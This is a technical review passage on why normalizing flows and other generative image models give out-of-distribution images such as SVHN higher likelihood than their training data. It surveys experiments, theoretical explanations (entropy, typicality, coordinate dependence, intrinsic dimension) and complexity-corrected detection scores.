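Schirrmeister and colleagues also checked how much of an image a model needs to reproduce Glow's ranking. For their crudest statistic, they took the difference between each pixel value and the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, used a 100-bin histogram to turn these differences into probabilities, and summed the log probabilities over the image. The total isn't a proper likelihood, but its correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83.

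They then cut each image into sixteen squares of 8 × 8 pixels, trained a small flow on the squares, and added up the sixteen log-likelihoods. A square might contain a wheel or part of a digit, but this flow cannot model how the squares relate to each other. Its likelihoods still had a correlation above 0.95 with those of the full Glow. Both figures come from SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, so part of the agreement may reflect the overall difference in smoothness between the two datasets.

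Changing the training data made little difference either. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained full Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small web photographs. The correlation between likelihoods was above 0.96 for every pair of these models, and 0.85 for models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST. A model trained only on house numbers therefore ranks images by likelihood in almost the same order as one trained only on animals and vehicles. This explains why detection fails on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but succeeds when the pair is reversed.

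Bits per dimension show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10's test images, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.40 bits per dimension and one trained on Tiny Images needed 3.41, a difference of about 30 bits out of more than 10,000 per image. Removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images did not change the results substantially. On SVHN, a less typical dataset, the model trained on SVHN needed 2.07 and the one trained on Tiny Images needed 2.34, a difference of about 830 bits per image.

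Flows may still learn something about objects. Glow produces its output in three parts, one after each stage of processing. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the first two parts from an SVHN image with the last part from a CIFAR-10 image, ran the flow backwards, and got a picture of the CIFAR-10 subject. They also held the last part fixed and adjusted the other two to maximize the likelihood, which blurred the fine detail but preserved the overall shape.

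The last part contains a quarter of the output values. Its contribution to the likelihood had a mean correlation of 0.26 between models trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. The contributions of the first two parts vary over a much wider range, so they dominate the total. Schirrmeister and colleagues used this finding to build a detector that scores only the last part.

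Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, took a RealNVP trained on CelebA and replaced its output values for a 10 × 10 square in the middle of an image with random ones. When they ran the flow backwards, the resulting image had a face in the square and was otherwise almost unchanged, even when the original came from SVHN or CIFAR-10. The flow had learned what faces look like, but it still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to faces.

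### Inside a coupling layer

RealNVP and Glow are built from affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into values that it keeps and values that it changes. A small neural network looks only at the kept values and produces a shift t and a log-scale s for every value that the layer changes:

y_keep = x_keep

y_change = (x_change + t(x_keep)) × exp(s(x_keep))

The layer is invertible because it leaves the kept values unchanged, so the network can compute the same t and s from them when the flow runs backwards. The layer adds the sum of its s values to the volume term.

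Training favors a large s because s adds directly to the log-likelihood. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and a large output has low density under the target Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only where −t is a good prediction of the value to be changed.

Suppose a flow has a single layer and pixel values are between 0 and 1. One pixel has the value 0.52, and the network predicts 0.50 from its neighbours. The shift subtracts the prediction, leaving 0.02, and a 25-fold stretch turns this into 0.5. The stretch adds ln 25, or about 3.2, to the log-likelihood, and the distance from the Gaussian's centre subtracts 0.5²/2, or about 0.1, for a net gain of 3.1. If the network had predicted 0.20 with the same stretch, the remainder of 0.32 would become 8 and reduce the log-likelihood by 32, for a net loss of nearly 29.

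A standard RealNVP uses a checkerboard pattern, so the neighbours of every changed pixel are among the kept ones. Predicting a pixel from its neighbours works on any smooth image, because a pixel surrounded by black, for example, is almost certainly black whatever the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the values of s and t in a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST. The network predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although its training data contained no digits, and s was especially large in the background and in large patches of one colour.

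This explains why a flow trained on complicated images assigns high likelihood to simpler ones. It also helps explain why the effect persists when the volume term is constant. Even without s, good predictions leave small remainders close to the Gaussian's centre.

### Hiding the neighbours

If predicting pixels from their neighbours causes the detection failures, hiding the neighbours should reduce them. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced checkerboard masks with horizontal ones, so that each layer changed one half of the image using only the other half. In a flow with three of these layers, the first predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second and third predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits.

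A network trained on images of clothes could not predict one half of a digit from the other. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encoded information about the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens with standard masks, where it would be harder to see.

They tried two ways to prevent it. The first, a cycle mask, divides the image into quadrants and changes each using only the previous one, so information from one quadrant has to pass through the other three before it returns. The second, a bottleneck, passes the information inside the networks for s and t through too few values to copy an image.

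| Change to RealNVP | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST has higher likelihood | SVHN has higher likelihood |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST still higher on average, by less | SVHN still higher on average, by less |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | CelebA similar but slightly lower |
| Narrow bottleneck | FashionMNIST much higher | SVHN still slightly higher |

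The flows used to compare masks had the same size and architecture, so the difference in results came from the order in which the layers received the pixels. Tightening the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of MNIST but left that of FashionMNIST unchanged, so the flow mainly lost the ability to describe images unlike its training data. Neither change fixed detection on the colour pair. Even where detection succeeded, on FashionMNIST against MNIST, the flow may have learned the typical layout of light and dark in clothing photographs rather than how to recognise clothes.

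### Training against a named dataset

Flows have enough capacity to tell the datasets apart, so a lack of capacity does not explain their failures. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another until it fell below a set threshold. The model separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in each pair it was trained to favour. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not require this separation, as a proposition in the same paper confirms.

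The separation didn't carry over to other datasets. A flow trained to favour CIFAR-10 over CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained against SVHN gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. So each flow had learned to reject the dataset it was trained against, which is much easier than recognising unfamiliar content. Testing on that dataset alone would not have revealed this. Kirichenko and colleagues note that an earlier experiment had more success using the far broader Tiny Images as outliers for a PixelCNN, which then gave CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than all the other benchmark datasets.

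### Convolutional and fully connected flows

The networks inside Glow are convolutional. They apply the same small filters at every position, so what they learn about flat patches in one place applies everywhere else. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced these networks with fully connected ones, which have separate weights for each position, and trained the modified model on FashionMNIST.

| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Bits per dimension | AUROC against MNIST |
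|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

The fully connected version modeled clothing photographs far worse but was far better at detecting digits. The likelihoods from fully connected models trained on FashionMNIST and on MNIST also had a correlation of only −0.2, compared with 0.85 for the convolutional models.

The two models differ in more than their connections. To fit the fully connected model on one graphics card, Schirrmeister and colleagues cut the number of steps at each stage from 32 to 8 and left some of its weights at their random starting values. These changes could explain part of the improvement. A model with separate weights for each position is also well suited to learning which pixels are usually black in clothing photographs, which is another low-level cue. The experiment shows that changing the architecture can reverse the ranking,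 but it doesn't show that the new ranking depends on content.

### Flows trained on classifier features

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained RealNVP flows on image features instead of pixels. They passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and used the 1,792 internal features it computed. The table compares the AUROCs of these flows with those of RealNVP trained on pixels.

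| Training data | OOD data | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The same type of flow performs far better on features than on pixels. The smaller number of dimensions probably does not explain the gain, since the images have 3,072 values, less than twice as many as the features. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute it to the semantic information in the features. This is plausible because EfficientNet was trained on labelled photographs that included many animals and vehicles. But its features can also carry colour and texture, and the paired datasets still differ in both.

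The exception is the standard pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The reversal is gone, but the flow scores only 0.733, while compressed file size alone scores 0.923 on the same pair. The paper doesn't explain why this pair remains difficult.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) develops the approach further by fitting flows to the features of an already trained classifier, and claims state-of-the-art detection for image classification.

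### Larger images and other models

Most of these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, and the detailed explanation concerns coupling layers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that their conclusions extend to other flows but did not test this. The broader finding, that simplifying an image raises its likelihood, is not limited to models with coupling layers. Two of the five flows that Osada and colleagues tested, iResNet and ResFlow, don't use them, and their experiments with PixelCNN++ also support the finding.

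The best evidence for larger images comes from *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024). Blurring an image raised its likelihood under the diffusion models tested. Estimated likelihood had an absolute correlation of 97% with PNG size, a measure of the information in an image, on face photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, which have 64 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images.

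They also ran the experiment in the other direction, steering generation towards high-likelihood images. Depending on how much noise remained when the steering began, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs. The training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images, even though the model assigns them much higher likelihood than the images that sampling does produce.

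Other results apply more narrowly. The finding that hidden information passes between layers concerns coupling flows. The correlations above 0.95 between full and patch-based models, and above 0.96 across training sets, come from Glow on 32 × 32 images. The detection result for fully connected Glow comes from one pair of greyscale datasets. All of these experiments concern generative models, so they don't show that classifier-based detectors use the same cues.

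The architectural remedies have also performed poorly outside the original dataset pairs. In *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) trained RealNVP on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The unmodified flow reached an AUROC of about 0.78. Training against some of the outliers gave 0.74, and adding cycle masks gave 0.70. Training on classifier features became unstable and collapsed after about 50 epochs.

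This was a small study with limited computing power, so it is only weak evidence that the remedies do harm. It shows that they don't reliably improve detection on a pair of datasets where the in-distribution images already tend to get higher likelihoods. Even the 0.78 may be partly due to image processing. Srivastava and colleagues shrank every image to 32 × 32, but Tiny ImageNet's images start at 64 × 64 and ImageNet-O's are generally much larger, so the two sets could differ in sharpness regardless of their content.

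## Theoretical explanations of why outliers receive high likelihood

Many kinds of models give smooth images high likelihood, but experiments on trained models can't show whether a perfect model would do the same. If it would, better training won't make likelihood a reliable OOD score. If it wouldn't, it might be possible to fix models trained on CIFAR-10 so that they no longer give SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Researchers have published arguments for both answers.

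### Entropy and divergence

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) splits the average log-likelihood of OOD data into an entropy term and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term. The entropy H(q) of a distribution q is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for a sample from q. The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average number of extra bits that a code built for p needs for the same samples.

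Let p be the trained model and q the distribution of the OOD images, or outliers. Adding and subtracting log q(x) inside the average gives

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log (q(x) / p(x))]

The first term on the right is −H(q) and the average in the second is KL(q‖p), so

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The same identity holds for the distribution p* of the training data. Outliers therefore have the higher average likelihood whenever

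H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

Training can only reduce the last term, because neither entropy depends on the model.

Suppose the training data consist of 1,024 equally common images, with an entropy of 10 bits, and the outliers consist of two equally common images, with an entropy of 1 bit. A model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the training images and gives each outlier 0.5%. Each training image then has a negative log-likelihood of 10.01 bits, almost the minimum. For each outlier it is log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 6.64 bits are divergence. This is 2.4 bits lower than for a training image, so each outlier receives a higher likelihood, although the model fits its training data almost perfectly and would generate an outlier only once in a hundred samples.

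The Glow measurements partly fit the same scheme. Average code length cannot be lower than entropy, so SVHN's entropy is at most about 6,320 bits, the average for an SVHN image under the model trained on SVHN. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the average SVHN image takes about 7,340 bits, so at least 1,020 of them must be divergence. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,640 bits under the same model, but nobody knows how much of this is entropy and how much is poor fit. If nearly all of it is entropy, the model is already close to perfect, and SVHN images receive higher likelihood because they are simpler. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

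They also extended the result from averages to single images. Let Z be the log-likelihood of a random outlier minus that of a random in-distribution image, with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ. Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(Z > 0) ≥ 1 − σ²/μ²

Ignoring ties, P(Z > 0) is one minus the AUROC of likelihood. A mean gap of three standard deviations therefore means an AUROC of at most 0.11. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection: An Entropic Perspective* returned to this line of explanation in 2026.

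### A second-order expansion around the mean image

Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier tried to predict the reversal from the variance of the pixel values. They approximated the model's log-density near a point x₀ by a quadratic:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ K (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of log p at x₀ and K is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the log-density curves. Averaging over q, averaging over p*, and subtracting cancels the constant:

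E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ gᵀ(mean_q − mean_p*) + ½ Tr{K(Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

If both datasets have mean x₀, the first term vanishes and Σ_q and Σ_p* are their covariance matrices. The log-density curves downwards near a peak, so a dataset that varies less around the mean tends to receive higher likelihood.

For a Glow with a constant volume term, they reduced K to one factor per colour channel:

gap ≈ −(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_q,c − V_p*,c)

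In this formula, σ² is the variance of the target Gaussian, α_c comes from the network's weights, and V is a channel's variance summed over all pixel positions, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

Putting in these values gives

gap ≈ (1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

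The network's weights enter the formula as squares, which can't be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. This agrees with the finding that neither averaging five models nor stopping training early removed the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues add that using another log-concave target distribution, such as a Laplace, would not change the sign of the difference. ImageNet has the largest pixel variance of their colour datasets, which is consistent with SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all receiving higher likelihoods than ImageNet under a model trained on ImageNet.

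The formula alone doesn't determine the size of the gap, because that depends on the α's. For a crude estimate, we can use a model that treats all 3,072 values as independent, with a single variance fitted to CIFAR-10. The gap is then (3,072/2) × (33.3/189.2), or about 270 nats (natural-log units; one nat is 1.44 bits). That equals 0.13 bits per dimension, about an eighth of the 1.075 measured for the ordinary Glow. On this estimate, smaller brightness variation alone would explain only a small part of the reversal.

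The derivation also rests on several assumptions. The quadratic expansion is accurate only near x₀, the mean image, and real images lie far from it. The datasets' means are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 brightness levels at some positions. The channel formula applies to constant-volume flows, not to standard Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude.

Just and Ghosal object that variances at single pixels ignore the joint distribution, which they illustrated with the ball in the hole of a doughnut. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, but variance 0.5 and no correlation in the outliers. The channel formula predicts a higher likelihood for the outliers. A Gaussian fitted to the training pairs gives them a lower log-likelihood, by 1.6 nats on average, because it assigns low likelihood to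 large differences between neighbours. The objection applies to the channel formula but not to the general one, whose covariance matrices include the correlations. The general formula is exact for a Gaussian model, though it misses any structure beyond pairs of pixels, such as the doughnut's hole.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that a second-order approximation amounts to treating the model as one broad Gaussian. If the data form separate clusters, an image near the overall mean can be far from all of them. They trained a Glow on the trousers and sneakers of FashionMNIST and gave each class its own target Gaussian. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680 for the Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE, so the digits became much less likely under both models.

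But separate clusters can't be the whole cause. Glow models trained on only one of the two classes, with a single target Gaussian, still gave digits far higher likelihood than the two-cluster model did (1,792 for the trouser model and 1,595 for the sneaker model). Kamoi and Kobayashi also needed class labels or a clustering step to group the images, and they used small subsets because the full datasets would have needed many clusters.

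### Typical sets in high dimensions

A high-dimensional distribution can have its highest density where it has almost no probability. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, every coordinate has variance 1, so a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 3,072. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell with a radius of about √3,072, or 55. The log-density at the centre is higher than on the shell by 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Samples practically never fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. A ball with half the shell's radius has 2^−3,072 of the volume of the full ball.

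Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that image models can assign high density to images they almost never generate. For example, a Gaussian centred on the all-grey image has its highest density there, but none of its samples look like that image. Similarly, their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one.

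The typical set contains the samples whose log-density is close to average. For M images it consists of all sequences that satisfy

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H(p) | ≤ ε

for a small constant ε. On this view, a detector should flag images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low.

*Machine Learning* (2025) restates the idea and adds that flows can assign outliers higher likelihood than in-distribution data if the outliers are closer to the peak in the low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood. In photographs, these directions correspond to fine detail, which would explain the reversal in Wang and colleagues' Gaussian.

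House numbers have slightly lower density than photographs under Glow's target Gaussian, so the shell picture doesn't apply directly inside a flow. This finding doesn't refute the typical-set argument, which concerns the density over images, because that density also includes the volume term. But it does mean that the Gaussian is an analogy rather than a description of how Glow works.

### Testing batches for typicality

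Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that works with any model whose likelihood one can compute or approximate.

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the model's entropy.
2. Average −log p(x) over a batch of M new images, and measure how far this is from the first average.
3. Repeat the second step on many batches resampled from held-out images of the training dataset, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the distances.
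4. Flag the new batch if its distance exceeds the threshold.

The likelihoods of single images vary widely, so those of the two datasets overlap. Averaging the likelihoods of M images shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M but doesn't change the average difference between the datasets. The table lists the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of in-distribution batches.

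| Model | Trained on | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The test reliably tells apart the datasets in the standard pairs once it has ten images from the same source. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, inputs do not arrive in batches that are all familiar or all unfamiliar. For example, a driving system may encounter a single unknown object.

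A larger batch doesn't help if the two datasets have similar likelihood distributions. NotMNIST consists of letters in many typefaces, but the PixelCNN gave it almost the same distribution of likelihoods as images of clothing, and the test flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size. When Glow was trained on CelebA's faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

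Because likelihood closely follows smoothness and compressibility, a typicality test on a dataset pair mostly checks whether a batch is about as smooth as the training data. The test can distinguish house numbers from photographs, whichever the model was trained on, but it would miss unfamiliar objects in photographs of ordinary complexity.

### What maximum likelihood leaves open

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the role of the training objective. Their proposition applies to any bounded density p, finite training set and finite set of OOD images. For any number c, however large, there is another density p′ that equals p at every training image and is at least c at every OOD image.

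The proof moves probability around:

1. Draw a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half of p's probability. Inside them, leave p unchanged.
2. Take away all the probability outside these balls, which is at least half.
3. Spread it evenly over tiny balls around the OOD images, with a total volume of 1/(2c). The density there is at least ½ ÷ 1/(2c), which equals c.

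Both densities have exactly the same training likelihood, so maximum likelihood does not favor either one. Which one the model learns depends on how training proceeds and on its architecture, including the bias of coupling layers toward smooth images.

p′ would be easy to rule out in practice because it gives zero density to almost every held-out photograph. A milder change avoids this by keeping 99.9% of the original density everywhere and moving the remaining 0.1% of the probability to tiny balls around the OOD images. The negative log-likelihood of each ordinary image then rises by only 0.0014 bits, too little to notice, while the density at the OOD images can be arbitrarily high. A good likelihood on held-out data therefore doesn't show that a model assigns low density to unfamiliar images.

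### Changing the coordinates

The argument in Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, applies even if the model is exactly right. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information in an image but alters its density:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Transforming data with an invertible function f lowers the density where f spreads points apart and raises it where f squeezes them together. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so the second point looks more anomalous. Recording the same two observations as y = x⁴ changes the densities to 0.62 and 50, so the first point now looks more anomalous.

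Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same answer under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. A threshold on density violates this principle. The typicality test does too, because under weak assumptions some invertible map turns the data into a uniform distribution, in which every point has the same density and is therefore typical. A density-based detector therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which for images are usually pixel values. That choice is partly a convention, since image files usually store light intensity on a nonlinear scale.

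Density depends on the choice of coordinates, so it can't guarantee outlier detection by itself, but this doesn't explain why smooth images in particular receive higher likelihoods. The argument also applies only to continuous data. An 8-bit image is one of a finite number of possibilities, and recoding it can't change its probability. Nalisnick and colleagues used a PixelCNN that assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and it still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. For that model, at least, the choice of coordinates can't have caused the reversal.

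### The case for estimation error

Lily Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the models are at fault. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang's group rejects the idea that in-distribution and out-of-distribution images occupy the same region of image space, and considers poor model fit the most likely cause. No photograph in the style of CIFAR-10 is also a cropped house number, so the true density of CIFAR-10 should be zero at every house number. A perfect model p would then give house numbers a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and the divergence KL(q‖p), where q is the distribution of house numbers, would be infinite. Nobody observes this, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem.

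A model that fits its data poorly can assign the highest density to a region with no data. If half of a dataset lies tightly around −1 and half around +1, the best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses an example of this kind to argue that higher likelihoods for outliers than for in-distribution data are to be expected from a model too simple for its data.

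Kamoi and Kobayashi found that small flows in two dimensions can also assign high likelihood to outliers. They trained the flows on two separate clusters and tested them on points in the gap between the clusters. With one target Gaussian, the outliers' average log-likelihood was −4.87, nearly as high as the data's −3.25. With two target Gaussians, the outliers' average fell to −40.11. A continuous invertible map can't split one cluster into two, so the flow with one target Gaussian left a region of high density between the clusters.

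Two results count against the simple claim that a generally poor fit causes the reversal and more training would fix it. In Just and Ghosal's tests on FashionMNIST against MNIST, the flows with the best fit were the worst detectors. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models detected OOD images as well as fully trained ones, and usually better, especially when the OOD images differed strongly in content. These results don't rule out errors confined to unfamiliar images, because the likelihood of held-out photographs hardly depends on the density a model assigns to other kinds of images.

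### Density, volume and intrinsic dimension

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) try to explain why models give certain outliers high likelihood but never generate them. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so both can be true if the region of high density has a tiny volume.

The Glow figures can be used to estimate the total probability that the CIFAR-10 model assigns to images in the style of SVHN. An entropy of 6,320 bits would imply about 2^6,320 such images. If the model gives each a probability of about 2^−7,340, their total probability is about 2^−1,020. This estimate is rough because it treats all house-number images as equally likely, but it shows that a model can assign each of them a higher likelihood than a typical photograph and still practically never generate a house number.

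Kamkari and colleagues link small volume to low local intrinsic dimension. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can change and still be the same kind of image. A point on a circle drawn in a plane has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although the plane has two dimensions. Simple images tend to have low intrinsic dimension because they can vary in few ways.

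A mixture of two widely separated Gaussians in three dimensions illustrates how a region can have high density but contain little probability. The first Gaussian contains nearly all the probability and is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and very thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The second contains a tiny share δ of the probability and is wide in one direction and thin in the other two. The density is higher at the centre of the second than at the centre of the first whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in a billion, it is a thousand times higher, yet only one sample in a million comes from the second Gaussian.

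This also explains the direction of the reversal. If the outliers had more intrinsic dimensions than the training data, a high-density region around them would have a large volume and therefore contain a lot of probability. The model would then generate such images, which it does not do.

To estimate the intrinsic dimension at an image, Kamkari and colleagues ask how a flow responds to small changes in its Gaussian input. They count the independent directions in which the image changes by more than a cut-off, which they calibrate on the training data. For diffusion models they use a related count based on the directions in which the model pushes a slightly noisy image back. Their detector then applies two thresholds:

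- If the likelihood is low, flag the image.
- If the likelihood is high but the intrinsic dimension is low, flag it as well.
- If both are high, accept it.

The table compares the AUROC of likelihood alone with that of the two-threshold test.

| Training data | OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
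| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The test corrects the reversed pairs without worsening results on the others, and it needs no second model. But the comparison favours it. Two thresholds don't give a single curve of detection rate against false alarms, so Kamkari and colleagues plot the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves at each false alarm rate. Finding the best pair requires the OOD images, which a working system doesn't have. Setting the second threshold to zero also reduces the test to likelihood alone, so its score can't fall below that of likelihood.

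These results also do not show that the test is sensitive to content. Intrinsic dimension is another measure of image simplicity, and the largest gains come on pairs whose OOD images are much simpler than the training data. The test reaches only about 0.65 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the two sets are closer in complexity.

### Where the accounts conflict

The main disagreement is over whether the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and they criticise the typicality, entropy and coordinate arguments for assuming overlap, sometimes only implicitly. Lily Zhang and colleagues agree with them on this point. If the distributions don't overlap, the true CIFAR-10 density can't favour SVHN's house numbers, so the nonzero likelihoods that models assign to them must be errors.

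They disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether poor fit is to blame, because flows also give outliers higher likelihood than their own samples. A flow is a perfect model of its own samples, so that comparison involves no estimation error. A defender of the estimation-error account can reply that the flow's density at house numbers is still wrong as a description of CIFAR-10. Both points can be true, since the density may be badly wrong at every house number while the error involves too little probability to detect in either the training images or the generated ones.

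Several of the other arguments are compatible. The entropy identity holds for any model with a density over the whole image space, provided its terms are finite, but how much of the gap comes from entropy remains open. Kirichenko and colleagues' proposition is compatible with every account, because it shows only that training likelihood doesn't determine whether outliers receive high likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues present their geometric explanation as complementary to the work on architecture, because the geometry explains how high density can coexist with negligible probability, and the architecture explains why the high density falls on smooth images.

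Typicality is a more disputed explanation. The researchers who independently reported the reversal on CIFAR-10 and SVHN considered it and decided that it was not crucial. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that the typicality test considers only the training data's entropy, so outliers can still have a normal likelihood if differences in their entropy and divergence offset each other. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still presents typical sets, estimation error and the dominance of low-level features as rival explanations.

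A synthetic experiment could separate estimation error from the other explanations. A program with a known density would generate varied training images but be unable to produce a chosen set of simpler outliers, so their true density would be zero. One would then train models of increasing size on increasing amounts of data. If the outliers' likelihood eventually dropped below that of the training images, estimation error would be the cause, and better models would be a remedy. If the outliers still had higher likelihood when the fit to the training distribution was nearly perfect, the error would be one that maximum likelihood doesn't correct in practice.

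Changing the contrast of images can separate the effect of entropy from that of intrinsic dimension. Halving the contrast of a set of photographs lowers their entropy (by one bit per dimension for a continuous density) but, apart from rounding, doesn't change the number of directions in which they can vary. Nalisnick and colleagues found that likelihood rises when photographs lose contrast, so a drop in intrinsic dimension isn't necessary for higher likelihood. A detector that counts directions with a fixed cut-off might still count fewer in the lower-contrast images. Measuring that count on the same photographs at several contrasts would show whether it depends on the number of directions or only on how far the pixels vary.

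## Tests of corrections for image complexity and background

If likelihood mostly depends on how simple an image is, one remedy is to estimate that effect and subtract it. Most of the corrections below compare the trained model's likelihood with that of a second, more general model. They usually improve the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but we can't tell from that pair what the corrected score depends on.

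Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is a better test because their photographs look alike and compress to nearly the same size. The classes overlap somewhat, which rules out a perfect AUROC, but the remaining difference in content is detectable. Schirrmeister and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.933 on this pair for a classifier trained with class labels and a large set of outlier images.

### Subtracting the compressed size

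Serrà and colleagues write L(x) for the compressed size of an image x in bits per dimension and compute

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

A high S counts as anomalous. The score needs no second network, and the only choice to make besides the model is the compressor.

S is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that encodes x in b bits acts like a model that gives x the probability p₀(x) = 2^−b, because these values add up to at most one over all possible images. Since L(x) = b/D,

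S(x) = (1/D) × log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a universal model, not tuned to any particular subject. If both models are equally plausible beforehand, a positive S means the universal model explains the image better than the trained one, which is a reason to call the image OOD.

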